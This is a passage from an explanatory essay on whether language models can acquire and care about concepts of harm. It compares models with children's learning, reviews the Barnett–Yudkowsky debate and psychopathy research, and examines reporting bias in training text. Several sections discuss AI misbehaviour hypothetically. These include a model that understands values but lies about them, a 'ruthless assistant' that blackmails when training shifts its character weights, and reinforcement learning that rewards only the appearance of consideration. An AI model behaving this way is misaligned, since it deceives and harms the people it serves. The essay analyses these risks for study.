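- On those 20 evenings both children have missed their nap, which makes her tease and makes him cry. The teasing itself has no effect.

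Both explanations predict exactly what the neighbour hears, so listening for another thousand evenings wouldn't help. The girl, however, can toss a coin each evening and tease her brother only if it lands heads, whatever her mood. The coin has no connection with naps. Using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, do(tease) means that she brings the teasing about in this way:

P(cries | tease) = 1 under both explanations

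P(cries | do(tease)) = 1 if teasing is the cause, but 0.2 if missed naps are

Suppose he cries on each of the first three evenings when the coin lands heads. This has a probability of 1 under the teasing explanation and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 under the nap explanation. A single evening of teasing without tears would have ruled out the teasing explanation. If the girl started out undecided, she should now favour it by 125 to 1, so she has learned that her teasing hurts him.

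Watching is sometimes enough, and intervening helps most when a possible cause is hidden. If the neighbour also knew about the naps, a single evening of teasing and tears after both children had napped would be strong evidence against the nap explanation.

Defenders of text can reply that people write about their interventions. If the girl records her coin tosses in a diary, anyone who reads it has her evidence, and so does a model trained on it. Recipes, advice to parents and reports of medical trials contain much evidence like this. Gopnik's contrast allows for it, since what people pass on includes what they discovered by acting.

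But a reader gets only the experiments that other people chose to do and write down. During pretraining, a model can't ask for another coin toss when it is unsure. The diary also has to mention the coin, because otherwise a reader can't tell its entries from the neighbour's observations. Few people record the small trials that teach a toddler when a poke is too hard.

These limits weaken once a model can act. A model that runs a program, sees an error and changes the code is intervening, and having read about many experiments may help it design its own. The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed training models mainly on this kind of experience. Harm is difficult to teach this way, though. A toddler can learn what biting does by biting someone, because a bite seldom does lasting damage, but developers can't let a capable system learn about serious harm by causing it.

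## The view that knowing human values is not the same as having them

Some researchers think the important difference between a child and a model is motivation. They doubt that a model would care about harm even if its concept of harm matched a person's exactly.

### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) takes its name from an old science fiction series that Yudkowsky had only heard about. In the series, alien ships can dematerialise and fly through asteroids. The heroes capture one, and their captain pries a control lever off its bridge and takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled.

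Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they propose raising an AI with loving but occasionally strict parents so that it becomes kind. Such an upbringing works on children because humans evolved machinery that responds to affection and scolding. People overlook this machinery because every child has it all the time, whereas scoldings happen only occasionally.

Yudkowsky compares an AI that becomes kind when people treat it kindly to an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. The animal needs more complex genes than one whose coat is always thick, because it must also sense cold and grow fur in response. Someone who watches the fur grow in a cold room may give the cold all the credit. Yudkowsky concludes that such an AI is harder to build than one that is simply kind, so developers who can't build a simply kind AI can't rely on a good upbringing instead.

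Children don't always copy what they receive, either. Those who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages develop a language with full grammar, which nobody around them spoke. Soviet schooling failed to produce selfless workers because, according to Yudkowsky, no known childhood makes human beings selfless. Similarly, he expects an AI built only to maximise the number of paperclips would still want paperclips after a loving childhood.

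The argument applies to text as well as to parents. A story about a boy who gets bitten may move a child who reads it, but pretraining on the same story only changes a model's weights so that the model predicts such stories better.

Yudkowsky asked in the essay whether programmers would really write, line by line, the code that makes an AI resent its low status. That part of the essay is dated, because a model trained on human writing can answer an insult resentfully, as many people in its training text did. Training can produce complicated human-like responses that no programmer designed, but a model may still copy what caring people say without having whatever makes people care.

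### Social instincts and the genome

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute tries to work out what the human machinery is. He divides the brain into two systems. The *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, starts with random settings and learns during a person's life. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that supply *innate drives*, which work roughly like the rewards in reinforcement learning. For example, they make pain bad and make eating good when a person is hungry. Byrnes thinks that compassion, friendship, spite and the sense of fairness all depend on such drives.

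The hard part is explaining how an inborn circuit could respond to a learned thought. A girl's cortex learns the concept of a boy in pain from scratch, so the concept is an unlabeled pattern of activity. Her genes can't have specified which pattern the Steering Subsystem should respond to.

Byrnes suggests that the brain gets round this with inborn circuits that respond to crude signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. The brain learns to produce the same response when she merely thinks of someone. That response briefly turns her attention away from the sensations of her own body. Any feeling her cortex represents at that moment probably belongs to the person she is thinking about, and the Steering Subsystem treats it that way. The same circuitry then makes the boy's pain feel bad to her if she likes him and good if she hates him.

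Byrnes thinks this circuit also makes people want others to think of them with pleasure. He considers this wish to be liked central to why people follow norms. It could explain why a father's change of expression matters so much to a child who has just bitten someone. Byrnes is confident about the basic division of the brain, but calls his examples of particular instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

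In an earlier post, *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes proposed that safety researchers reverse-engineer these instincts. If he is right about the circuit, a faithful copy would make an AI spiteful as well as compassionate, so developers would also have to change the design.

The AI researcher Alex Turner starts from the same difficulty. Genes can build a sugar detector on the tongue, but they can't find the concept of hurting someone on purpose in a brain that hasn't learned it yet. He argues that genes therefore can't specify human values directly, and that people must acquire their values during their lives, as simple reward signals shape what they learn to care about.

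In Turner's argument, lived experience matters because values form through the rewards it brings. The argument also offers some hope for AI, because if crude rewards and a good learning process are enough to produce people who care about each other, developers might get a similar result without copying much of the brain. Byrnes's theory requires more specialised machinery, including a way to tell another person's feelings from one's own. The two therefore seem to differ on how much developers would have to add to a learner before a good upbringing, or good training text, could make it kind.

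### The argument over GPT-4

By 2023, chatbots could answer many everyday moral questions sensibly. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make some prominent pessimists less worried, namely Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. They had often illustrated the danger with stories about instructions that went wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

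Barnett distinguished three things that developers might achieve:

- The AI *understands* human values, in the sense that it represents them somewhere.
- People can *specify* human values, because they have something they can consult that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does.
- The AI *cares* about human values and acts on them.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them. His argument was about specification. An AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gave its judgements openly when people asked. MIRI had expected getting such judgements from an AI to be difficult, and Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

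Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get them into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting them into its predictions. Barnett answered that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

Another participant tried to summarize the disagreement, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. If human values are complex, training is unlikely to produce an AI that has them by luck. But if a model already represents those values, developers may only need to give the AI a short instruction to consult that representation. The instruction could be short because picking out one of a million concepts that a model already has takes roughly 20 bits of information, however complicated the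 concept is, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

A model's knowledge of people makes human values easier to describe as a training target, but it also makes similar targets easier to describe. "What people value" and "what people will approve of" may be equally easy to pick out, and training could settle on either if both earn good ratings. One commenter similarly argued that the goal a system ends up with depends on which goals are both simple, given what it already knows, and successful in training.

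A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Defenders replied that a stranger would lack context and think too slowly to advise on every decision, whereas a language model inside the system could follow its reasoning as it happened. This is a good answer to worries about the quality of the advice, but it doesn't explain why the system would follow it.

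Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shared the critics' view, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences. He doubted that more powerful systems would do so robustly. They might also care about something else, such as accurate prediction, or their apparent concern might break down when they pursued their goals more forcefully. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make a model that users couldn't trick into misbehaving, without relying on separate filters. That is a better test of caring than asking a model moral questions, because it shows whether the model still acts on its answers when someone tries to stop it.

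### Psychopathy as a test case

Studying people with psychopathy may show whether someone can know what is wrong without caring about it. Psychologists associate psychopathy with dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. If understanding morality requires caring about others, they should understand it poorly.

Much of the research uses a task that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed to test whether children can tell *moral* wrongs from *conventional* ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children can do this by age four. They say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

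In 1995, the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to 10 psychopathic offenders and 10 other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as most adults do, but the psychopathic offenders treated both kinds of wrong alike. Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths see hitting someone as no different from breaking a dress code.

The details don't fit that conclusion well. Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the psychopathic offenders tended to say that nothing on the list would be fine even if an authority allowed it, including both hitting and the conventional offences. Blair suspected that they wanted to seem reformed in the hope of early release. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they understood.

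Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012). They gave 109 imprisoned offenders, with varying degrees of psychopathy, a list of acts. They told the offenders that half the acts would be wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to identify that half. An offender's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did. Intelligence mattered far more, explaining 54% of the variation according to Levy. However, offenders who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy did somewhat worse.

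Levy argues that the new version tests something else, because it asks offenders to predict which acts ordinary people would consider wrong whatever the rules say. An anthropologist could answer such questions about a community whose morality she rejects. Knowing that exactly half the acts belong in each group also makes the task easier. Levy thinks that many psychopaths have learned how others use moral words without believing the judgements those words express. A language model that answers a moral question correctly may likewise have learned only how people use moral words.

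Larger bodies of evidence also suggest that any difference in moral judgement is small. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas about harming one person to save several, and of 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Squared, these figures suggest that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the choices and about 1% in the reasoning. Even the larger figure may not reflect a failure to understand, because the researchers counted willingness to sacrifice the one person as unusual, and some moral philosophers think that choice is correct.

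Some studies find a clearer gap between judgement and action. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reported that students with strong psychopathic traits differed from others in what they would choose to do, but not in what they judged acceptable. However, *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy did affect moral judgements when researchers separated emotional distress from physical harm. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study suggesting that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

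These studies support the view that a person can know a good deal about right and wrong without caring much. They also count against the hope that lived experience is enough to make a learner care, since people with psychopathy have bodies and grow up among other people. But they are weak evidence about how likely a model is to have the same problem. A man who robs someone, knowing it hurts them, does it because he wants the money. That desire came from evolution and his own life, before he weighed it against the harm. Pretraining doesn't give a model a desire for money in the same way.

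### The argument from imitation

The main reply to this view rests on a difference between people and models. A person can know how decent people behave without wanting to behave that way, but in a model trained to imitate people, the predictions that contain this knowledge also produce the model's behaviour. Suppose a user asks a model to help threaten a colleague. If the model predicts that the assistant in this conversation is decent, the most likely continuation is a refusal, so it refuses without needing a separate desire to be decent.

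One commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but he thought it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises, much as a person's would. Another commenter, Max H, thought the word "predictor" was still a useful reminder that a model only outputs probabilities for the next token, and that programmers decide what to do with them. Max H doubted that current models had anything that deserved to be called motivation.

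A simple formula shows how much the argument from imitation can establish. Suppose a model has learned how many kinds of character behave, and let c stand for the kind it is imitating. The probability that it performs some act is then

P(act | situation) = Σ꜀ P(act | c, situation) × P(c | situation)

The first term on the right represents the model's knowledge of how each kind of character behaves. The second is the weight the model gives each kind in the present situation. For example, the model might know only two kinds of assistant, a decent one that never blackmails anyone and a ruthless one that does so 60% of the time when it would help. If the ruthless assistant has a weight of 0.05, the chance of blackmail is 3%. If further training raises that weight to 0.5, the chance rises to 30%, even though the model has learned nothing new about either character.

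The reply is therefore right that a model's knowledge can directly shape its behaviour, but that includes its knowledge of cruelty as well as kindness. Training on more text about good people helps the model imitate them accurately, but doesn't ensure that it will do so in a particular case. The closest such a model can come to having good values is to give nearly all the weight to decent characters, even in situations where most of its training text would lead it to expect a ruthless one.

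Reinforcement learning complicates this picture because it strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, whether or not any character in the training text would have behaved that way. The model's knowledge of people can still influence this stage. Stephen McAleese pointed out in the same discussion that the model that scores the answers may start out as a pretrained language model, and so should contain all of that model's knowledge. But if the scores reward answers for looking considerate, training can strengthen the appearance of consideration even when the scoring model can distinguish it from real consideration.

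## Why children need so much less language

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that models train on. Either they get better data, as people who think concepts need experience would expect, or they are better learners. If children's data is better, developers could narrow the gap by collecting similar data, but if children are better learners, training a model on recordings of a whole childhood might achieve little.

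### The size of the gap

A young child hears between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, according to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, and at most about 30 to 40 million by the age of three. Many current models train on 1 to 10 trillion words, by the estimate in Feng and Frank (2026), *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. Anthropic's disclosure for Claude Opus 5 gave more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which is about 7.5 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. Compared with the highest figure for a three-year-old, that is

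7.5 trillion words ÷ 40 million words ≈ 190,000

A child who hears only 100,000 words a month hears 3.6 million by age three, and the model gets about 2 million times as much language. Even the child who hears the most would have to listen for more than half a million years to match the model.

These ratios compare how much language the child and the model received, but the model may have needed much less to learn what a three-year-old can do. Opus 5 can also write software and discuss tax law. A fairer test is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

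### LeCun's count of bytes

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that counting words gives the wrong picture because children also see. In talks and posts he has compared the data reaching a four-year-old's brain through the eyes with the text used to train a large model:

- Waking time: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds
- Optic nerves: 2 million fibres × 1 byte per second = 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second
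- Vision in total: about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes
- Text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

By this count, the child has received slightly more data than the model. LeCun concludes that AI will not reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone and needs to learn from rich sensory data such as video.

The result depends heavily on the rate per fibre. LeCun used 10 bytes per second in an earlier version, which would make the child's total about 13 times that of the text. But neighbouring fibres carry similar signals, and most of what a child sees at one moment was there a moment before. Software can often shrink raw video a hundredfold by removing such repetition. The same reduction in the optic nerve's data would leave the child with about an eightieth of the text's total. That correction is probably too large, since the retina removes some of the repetition before the signal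 reaches the nerve, but nobody can tell from the byte count alone which total is larger.

Bytes are also the wrong unit, because they measure how much a channel carries, whereas information in the mathematical sense depends on how unexpected the signal is. A signal with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a certain one carries none. A baby who stares at a blank ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 billion bytes by LeCun's count and learns almost nothing after the first few seconds. Even unpredictable signals, such as the exact flicker of leaves outside a window, may be useless for a given purpose. The sentence "He did it on purpose" takes 20 bytes and can answer a question that an afternoon of video would not.

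Children born blind receive none of these visual bytes and still learn to talk, so learning a language can't require vision. LeCun's point is stronger for knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as how a stack of plates will fall.

### How the two inputs differ

Children hear language as a continuous stream of sound without marked word boundaries, in the order of the day's events, whereas a model in pretraining gets finished passages written by millions of strangers, usually in shuffled order.

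What a child hears and sees is also repetitive. Utterances in CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed talk between children and adults, average about four words (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024, *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*). Young children see the same few objects again and again, which gives them many chances to connect those objects with their names.

Most of the talk a child hears comes from a few people. To measure the effect, Feng and Frank trained 144 small models on the speech around 16 children, each on 100,000 words from around one child. They then tested each model on new speech from around every child. The models predicted speech from around their own child better by an average of 0.77 bits per word, which means they gave each word about 1.7 times the probability. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from a model's training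 sample, such as names and terms that one household uses, though these made up only 6% of the test. The speech around the children therefore differed mainly in vocabulary, and the models showed little sign of having learned different grammars.

Speech to children refers to visible objects less often than one might expect. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an AI model rated whether each utterance in recordings from children's head-mounted cameras referred to a visible object. About 10% did, though a check against human ratings suggested the true figure was nearer 16%. The rest included talk about absent things and talk about no object.

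Finally, people respond to the child. Parents don't usually adjust their language finely to a child's level, as Frank notes, but they do answer her questions and name what she holds up. In 2025, the psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues proposed a framework for language learning centred on the child's activity. In it, children build up language by exploring with all their senses, and what they can learn from changes as their physical and social skills grow. For example, a baby who starts to crawl can fetch a shoe and hear someone name it. The framework plausibly explains why a child's data might be better than text, but doesn't measure how much each ingredient contributes.

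### Training models on what children hear

Researchers can test whether the words children hear are better for learning by keeping the learner the same and changing the words. In 2024, Feng, Goodman and Frank did this by training separate GPT-2 models on 24.5 million words from each of five sources. One test gave the models pairs of nearly identical sentences and checked whether they gave the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Another measured how well the models' internal representations of words matched people's ratings of how similar the words are, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

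| Source of training text | Grammar | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Real talk with children (CHILDES) | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| Invented talk with children, written by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| Mixture of speech, children's books and other text | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Models trained on real conversations with children did no better on grammar than models trained on an encyclopedia, and did worst of all on word meaning. Starting with simpler sentences didn't help either. When the researchers ordered the CHILDES text by the children's ages, models scored 75.6% with the youngest first, 77.6% with the oldest first and 76.9% in random order. Feng and colleagues concluded that children probably owe their efficiency to how they learn rather than to the language they hear.

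That conclusion is sound for transcripts. But a transcript of a father saying "Look, he's crying" leaves out the boy, the bite that made him cry and the father's tone. It also can't respond to the learner. The experiment therefore shows that the wording of child-directed speech doesn't explain why children need so much less language, but it provides little evidence about whether experience helps.

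*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews attempts to train models on realistic amounts of language, which reached similar results. The models generally fell short of people on grammar, and more realistic text had mixed effects. The review also questions how realistic the attempts were. Many came from BabyLM, a competition that limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. In one year's winning entry, only about 10% of the training text was speech to children. Entrants also let their models go through the text several times. A model that makes 10 passes over 100 million words has processed a billion, whereas a child hears each sentence once, so the gap between the learners is wider than the word limits suggest. The 2024 comparison had the same weakness, since its GPT-2 models went through their text 20 times.

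Training on a single family's speech gives poorer results still. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used transcripts from 20 English-speaking families, with about 1,000 to 725,000 tokens each. GPT-2 models trained on one family averaged 55% on grammar, while a model trained on all the families together, with 2.8 million tokens, reached 67%. Agreement with human judgments of word similarity was also higher for the combined model, at 0.15 compared with 0.05. On a test of everyday physical, spatial and social reasoning, the models stayed at chance, around 50%. Even a child who hears only 100,000 words a month hears more language by age three than all 20 families' transcripts contain, so the models may have failed for lack of data.

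### Adding what the child sees

Transcripts could be poor training data because they leave out the scene in which the words were spoken. A network trained on 61 hours of video and speech from one child's head-mounted camera learned to connect many words with the things they name (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*).

Frank, Tan and colleagues scaled this up to 2,441 hours from 48 children. Training moved the representation of each utterance closer to that of the video frame that accompanied it, and moved mismatched pairs apart. The researchers tested the models on 60 common objects by giving them a word and four photographs and having them pick the match. The best model scored 81.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

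But the part of that model that processed images had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. When the researchers trained this part on the children's own video instead, the model performed far worse, though still better than guessing. This weakens the practical case for LeCun's argument about bytes. The child's visual stream may contain enough to learn from, but one of the better current methods for learning to see couldn't get nearly as much out of it as out of internet photographs. Children may do better because evolution has already shaped their visual system, or because they learn to see more efficiently.

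Well-matched speech helped much more than the rest. Training only on the roughly 10% of utterances that referred to something visible raised the score to 88.8%, and removing those utterances lowered it sharply. Adults therefore make learning words much easier when they name what a child is looking at.

When Frank and colleagues compared the best model's representations of nouns with adults' judgements of how related the nouns are, though, the correlation was 0.31, while a simple model trained on the same utterances without pictures reached 0.45. Vision added something that the words lacked, but even for concrete nouns, the words around a noun were a better guide to how people think of it. This gives some support to Piantadosi and Hill's view that relations between words carry much of their meaning.

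### Why later words come more easily

Children also seem to become better learners over time. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later the same child may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

Frank's 2026 paper on word learning turns this observation into a number. It starts from a common picture of vocabulary growth in which each word is a bucket, each time the child hears it adds a drop, and the child knows the word once the bucket is full. Frank lets the drops grow as the child gets older. The odds that a child of age t says a particular word are given by

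ln(odds) = ξ + κ ln(t / a₀) + ln H − δ

Here ξ is the child's basic efficiency, δ is the difficulty of the word, a₀ is a reference age, and H is a constant for the number of waking hours. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by 2^κ. If every hour of listening counts equally, κ is 1 and the odds double.

Suppose a child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saying "spoon" at 12 months. With κ = 1, the chance at 24 months would be about 1 in 500. With κ = 10.6, the odds would grow about 1,550-fold and the chance would be 61%.

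Frank fitted the formula to parents' repeated reports on which words their children said, covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. The average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3 in each of five datasets. Frank then trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of child-directed speech, roughly the total a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly they improved on individual words. The models' κ values clustered around 1, both within a single training run and across a series of models trained on between half a million and 24 million words. Each doubling of the data removed about the same share of a model's remaining avoidable error, while the children's returns kept rising.

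A learner who gets more out of each new piece of data will need much less of it in the long run, so acceleration could explain a good part of the gap. Frank gives two main reasons for the acceleration. Memory, attention and processing speed mature during the first three years. Children also use the language they already have to learn more, as when the rest of a sentence shows what an unfamiliar word must mean. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* covers more than 2,500 children. It found that children recognise words faster and more accurately as they get older, and that the faster ones tended to gain vocabulary more quickly. But improvement in recognition wasn't specifically linked to growth in vocabulary, so the cause remains uncertain.

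The estimate of κ also calls for caution because it relies on parents' reports of what their children said, and one-year-olds may understand a word long before they can pronounce it. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from better control of the mouth. Frank acknowledges that the reports mix vocabulary with speaking ability. Speaking ability seems unlikely to fully explain a gap as large as the one between 1 and 10, but a direct test of understanding would be better evidence.

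A large language model can use a new word correctly after seeing one definition in a prompt, so the result doesn't mean that all language models learn words slowly. Frank replies that this ability usually appears only after far more training than any child gets. Children develop a similar ability from a few million words.

Showing models what the words refer to didn't produce the acceleration either. Frank, Tan and colleagues compared their picture-matching models with children and found that the models began to learn from small amounts of data and improved gradually, while the children started later and then improved much more steeply.

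### A thousand recorded days

Uri Hasson's group at Princeton reached a seemingly different result. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes recordings of 17 infants in 15 American homes, made for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained eight models, each on the recordings of a different child from the project. Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian science magazine *N + 1* that *Science* published the research in November 2026.

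The speech around each child totaled between 6 and 27 million words. The researchers transcribed it and had a computer voice read the transcripts aloud, which removed the background noise. Each model began with random settings and no knowledge of words or speech sounds. One part learned to divide the sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. The models received the speech day by day in its original order. At the end of each simulated day, the researchers also trained them again on samples from earlier days, mostly recent ones, to imitate how sleep is thought to strengthen memories.

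The models learned to distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English, and their vocabularies grew at about the same time as the children's. At matching stages of vocabulary growth, the fitted curves for model and child differed by 22 days on average. The number of words a model learned depended heavily on how much speech it was trained on. For the child the researchers call Coral, a model trained on all the speech learned nearly all of 649 common words in 24 months, but one trained on 30% of it learned only 80.

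Coral's model also relied on replay. It struggled to learn words from one to five exposures to each day's speech, and needed about 25 to 30. Coral's home supplied around 10 million words a year, so the model processed the equivalent of at least 250 million. There is good evidence that sleep helps infants consolidate new words, but none that a baby's brain goes over each day's speech 25 times. If the brain doesn't do this, the model still learns much less than a child from each hearing.

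The close match is also less impressive than it sounds, because Raviv and colleagues fitted three settings to each child's own vocabulary record. They chose the amount of replay that best reproduced the child's progress, set how often the model updated its weights using the age at which the child understood 50 words, and timed the rise in the rate of word learning using the age at which the child knew about half the list. The models closely reproduced the ages at which different children reached the halfway point, but the researchers had used those ages in the fitting. The models only partly reproduced the steepness of each child's growth. The result shows that one design can be tuned to fit eight quite different children. A stronger test would fix the settings in advance and use them to predict a ninth child's vocabulary growth.

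None of this conflicts with Frank's finding, because the two projects measure different things. Frank asks whether a learner gets more out of each additional word over time when the training procedure doesn't change to help it. The Princeton group asks whether some plausible learner could follow a child's timetable using only the speech a child hears. Its procedure builds in some of the acceleration, since the daily amount of speech rises from two hours to eight by 14 months and the part that learns words speeds up on a schedule. If Frank is right that maturation drives acceleration, this schedule is a crude version of maturation. Applying Frank's measure to the Princeton models, with and without the schedule, would show how much of their growth comes from the schedule.

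Raviv and colleagues emphasise how much structure everyday speech contains, while Frank emphasises how the learner changes. Together, the experiments make it unlikely that the wording of child-directed speech explains the data gap, and they favour a difference in the learner. They do not show how much responsiveness matters, because every model learned from a recording and none could point at a toy, ask what it was called and get an answer.

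### What word counts can't show about harm

All of these experiments treat learning a word as much simpler than having the concept. A parent's tick next to "hit" on a checklist shows that the child says the word, but not whether she would apply it to a boy who swung his arm without looking. The Princeton models counted as having learned "hurt" once they could reliably predict its sounds, which they could do without connecting the word to injury.

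The picture-matching experiments come closer to studying meaning, but only for nouns that name visible objects. Frank and colleagues chose these nouns deliberately, and point out that children probably need more help from the surrounding language to learn verbs. Matching words to pictures would work even less well for "on purpose", since a photograph seldom shows what someone meant to do.

The everyday knowledge test in *Baby Scale* included social reasoning, and the models failed that part. But they were at chance on the whole test, including the questions about objects and space, so the failure isn't evidence that social concepts in particular need experience. It also isn't evidence about models trained on a million times as much text.

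A child's vocabulary can even mislead us about when she acquired a concept. Infants respond to what other people are trying to do before they can say much, so a child may already have some idea of intention when she learns the phrase "on purpose". A text-trained model has no such earlier stage, so it has to get the phrase and whatever understanding goes with it from the same text.

The data gap is therefore weak evidence that a model's concept of harm lacks detail. Even a slow learner may form a detailed concept after millions of passages about people hurting each other. Slow learning would be a bigger problem where examples are scarce, as with cruelty that people rarely write about or that a new technology has only just made possible.

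## How the selection of text distorts what it teaches

How much a model reads about a particular kind of cruelty depends only partly on how often it happens. Each step between an event and the training text, from someone noticing it to a filter keeping the account, favours some events over others.

### From a bus to a training set

Two teenagers on a bus imitate an old man's stammer. A woman gives the man her seat, partly because she feels sorry for him and partly because she wants to get away from the boys.

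Most of the other passengers are looking at their phones and notice nothing. The old man will remember the imitation for years, though the boys may forget it by the next stop. The woman may not realise she had a second reason for moving.

One passenger thinks the incident is worth a post on a forum. A post needs a point, so she leaves things out. If she writes about rude teenagers, she probably won't mention the seat, and if she writes about the kindness of strangers, the woman comes across as simply kind. Neither version includes the wish to get away, because the passenger couldn't see it.

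The old man tells his daughter about it in a private message. The local newspaper wouldn't print the story, though it would print one about a stabbing on the same bus. A *crawler*, a program that downloads web pages automatically, will collect the forum post only if people can read it without logging in.

Then the developers filter what the crawler collected. The post quotes what the boys said, so a filter for abusive language may remove it. If the passenger typed the post in a hurry, a quality filter may remove it too. The newspaper's report of the stabbing is edited and contains no insults, so it would probably pass both filters.

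### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term *reporting bias* for the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. As a formula:

frequency in text ∝ frequency in the world × chance of a report

Suppose a city sees 10 million small kindnesses and 1,000 assaults in a year, so kindnesses are 10,000 times as common. If people write one account of every assault but of only one kindness in a million, the text will contain 1,000 accounts of assaults and 10 of kindnesses. Assaults then appear 100 times as often as kindnesses, and anyone who took the text at face value would be wrong about the ratio by a factor of a million.

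Smaller biases at each stage can multiply into one this large. If noticing, writing, publishing, crawling and filtering each favour assaults over kindnesses by only 16 to 1, the combined advantage is 16⁵, or about a million to 1. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't correct the misleading ratio. Ten times as much would contain 10,000 assaults and 100 kindnesses.

Gordon and Van Durme looked for such distortions in phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Even with "inhaled" and "exhaled" added, the count for breathing was almost a million lower than the count for "murdered". "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time".

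Their figures for crashes allow a rough estimate of the second term in the formula, because the real numbers are known:

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The text also covers crashes from other years and countries, so only the comparison between rows means much. Plane crashes got about 18,000 times as many mentions per crash as car crashes. Motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

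Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons for this distortion: people leave out what their readers already know, and they write about what interests them. They also write more about what they value, so a report on a forest fire will count the homes destroyed and the people killed, but seldom the chipmunks killed. Some knowledge is so basic that hardly anyone states it, such as the fact that people do things for reasons, including to avoid suffering.

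Text frequencies are still informative. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites an older finding that the web frequency of common word pairs correlated at about 0.6 with people's judgements of their plausibility. The distortion is worst for events too ordinary to mention or too shocking to leave out, which include many acts of kindness and harm.

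### Whether larger models correct for it

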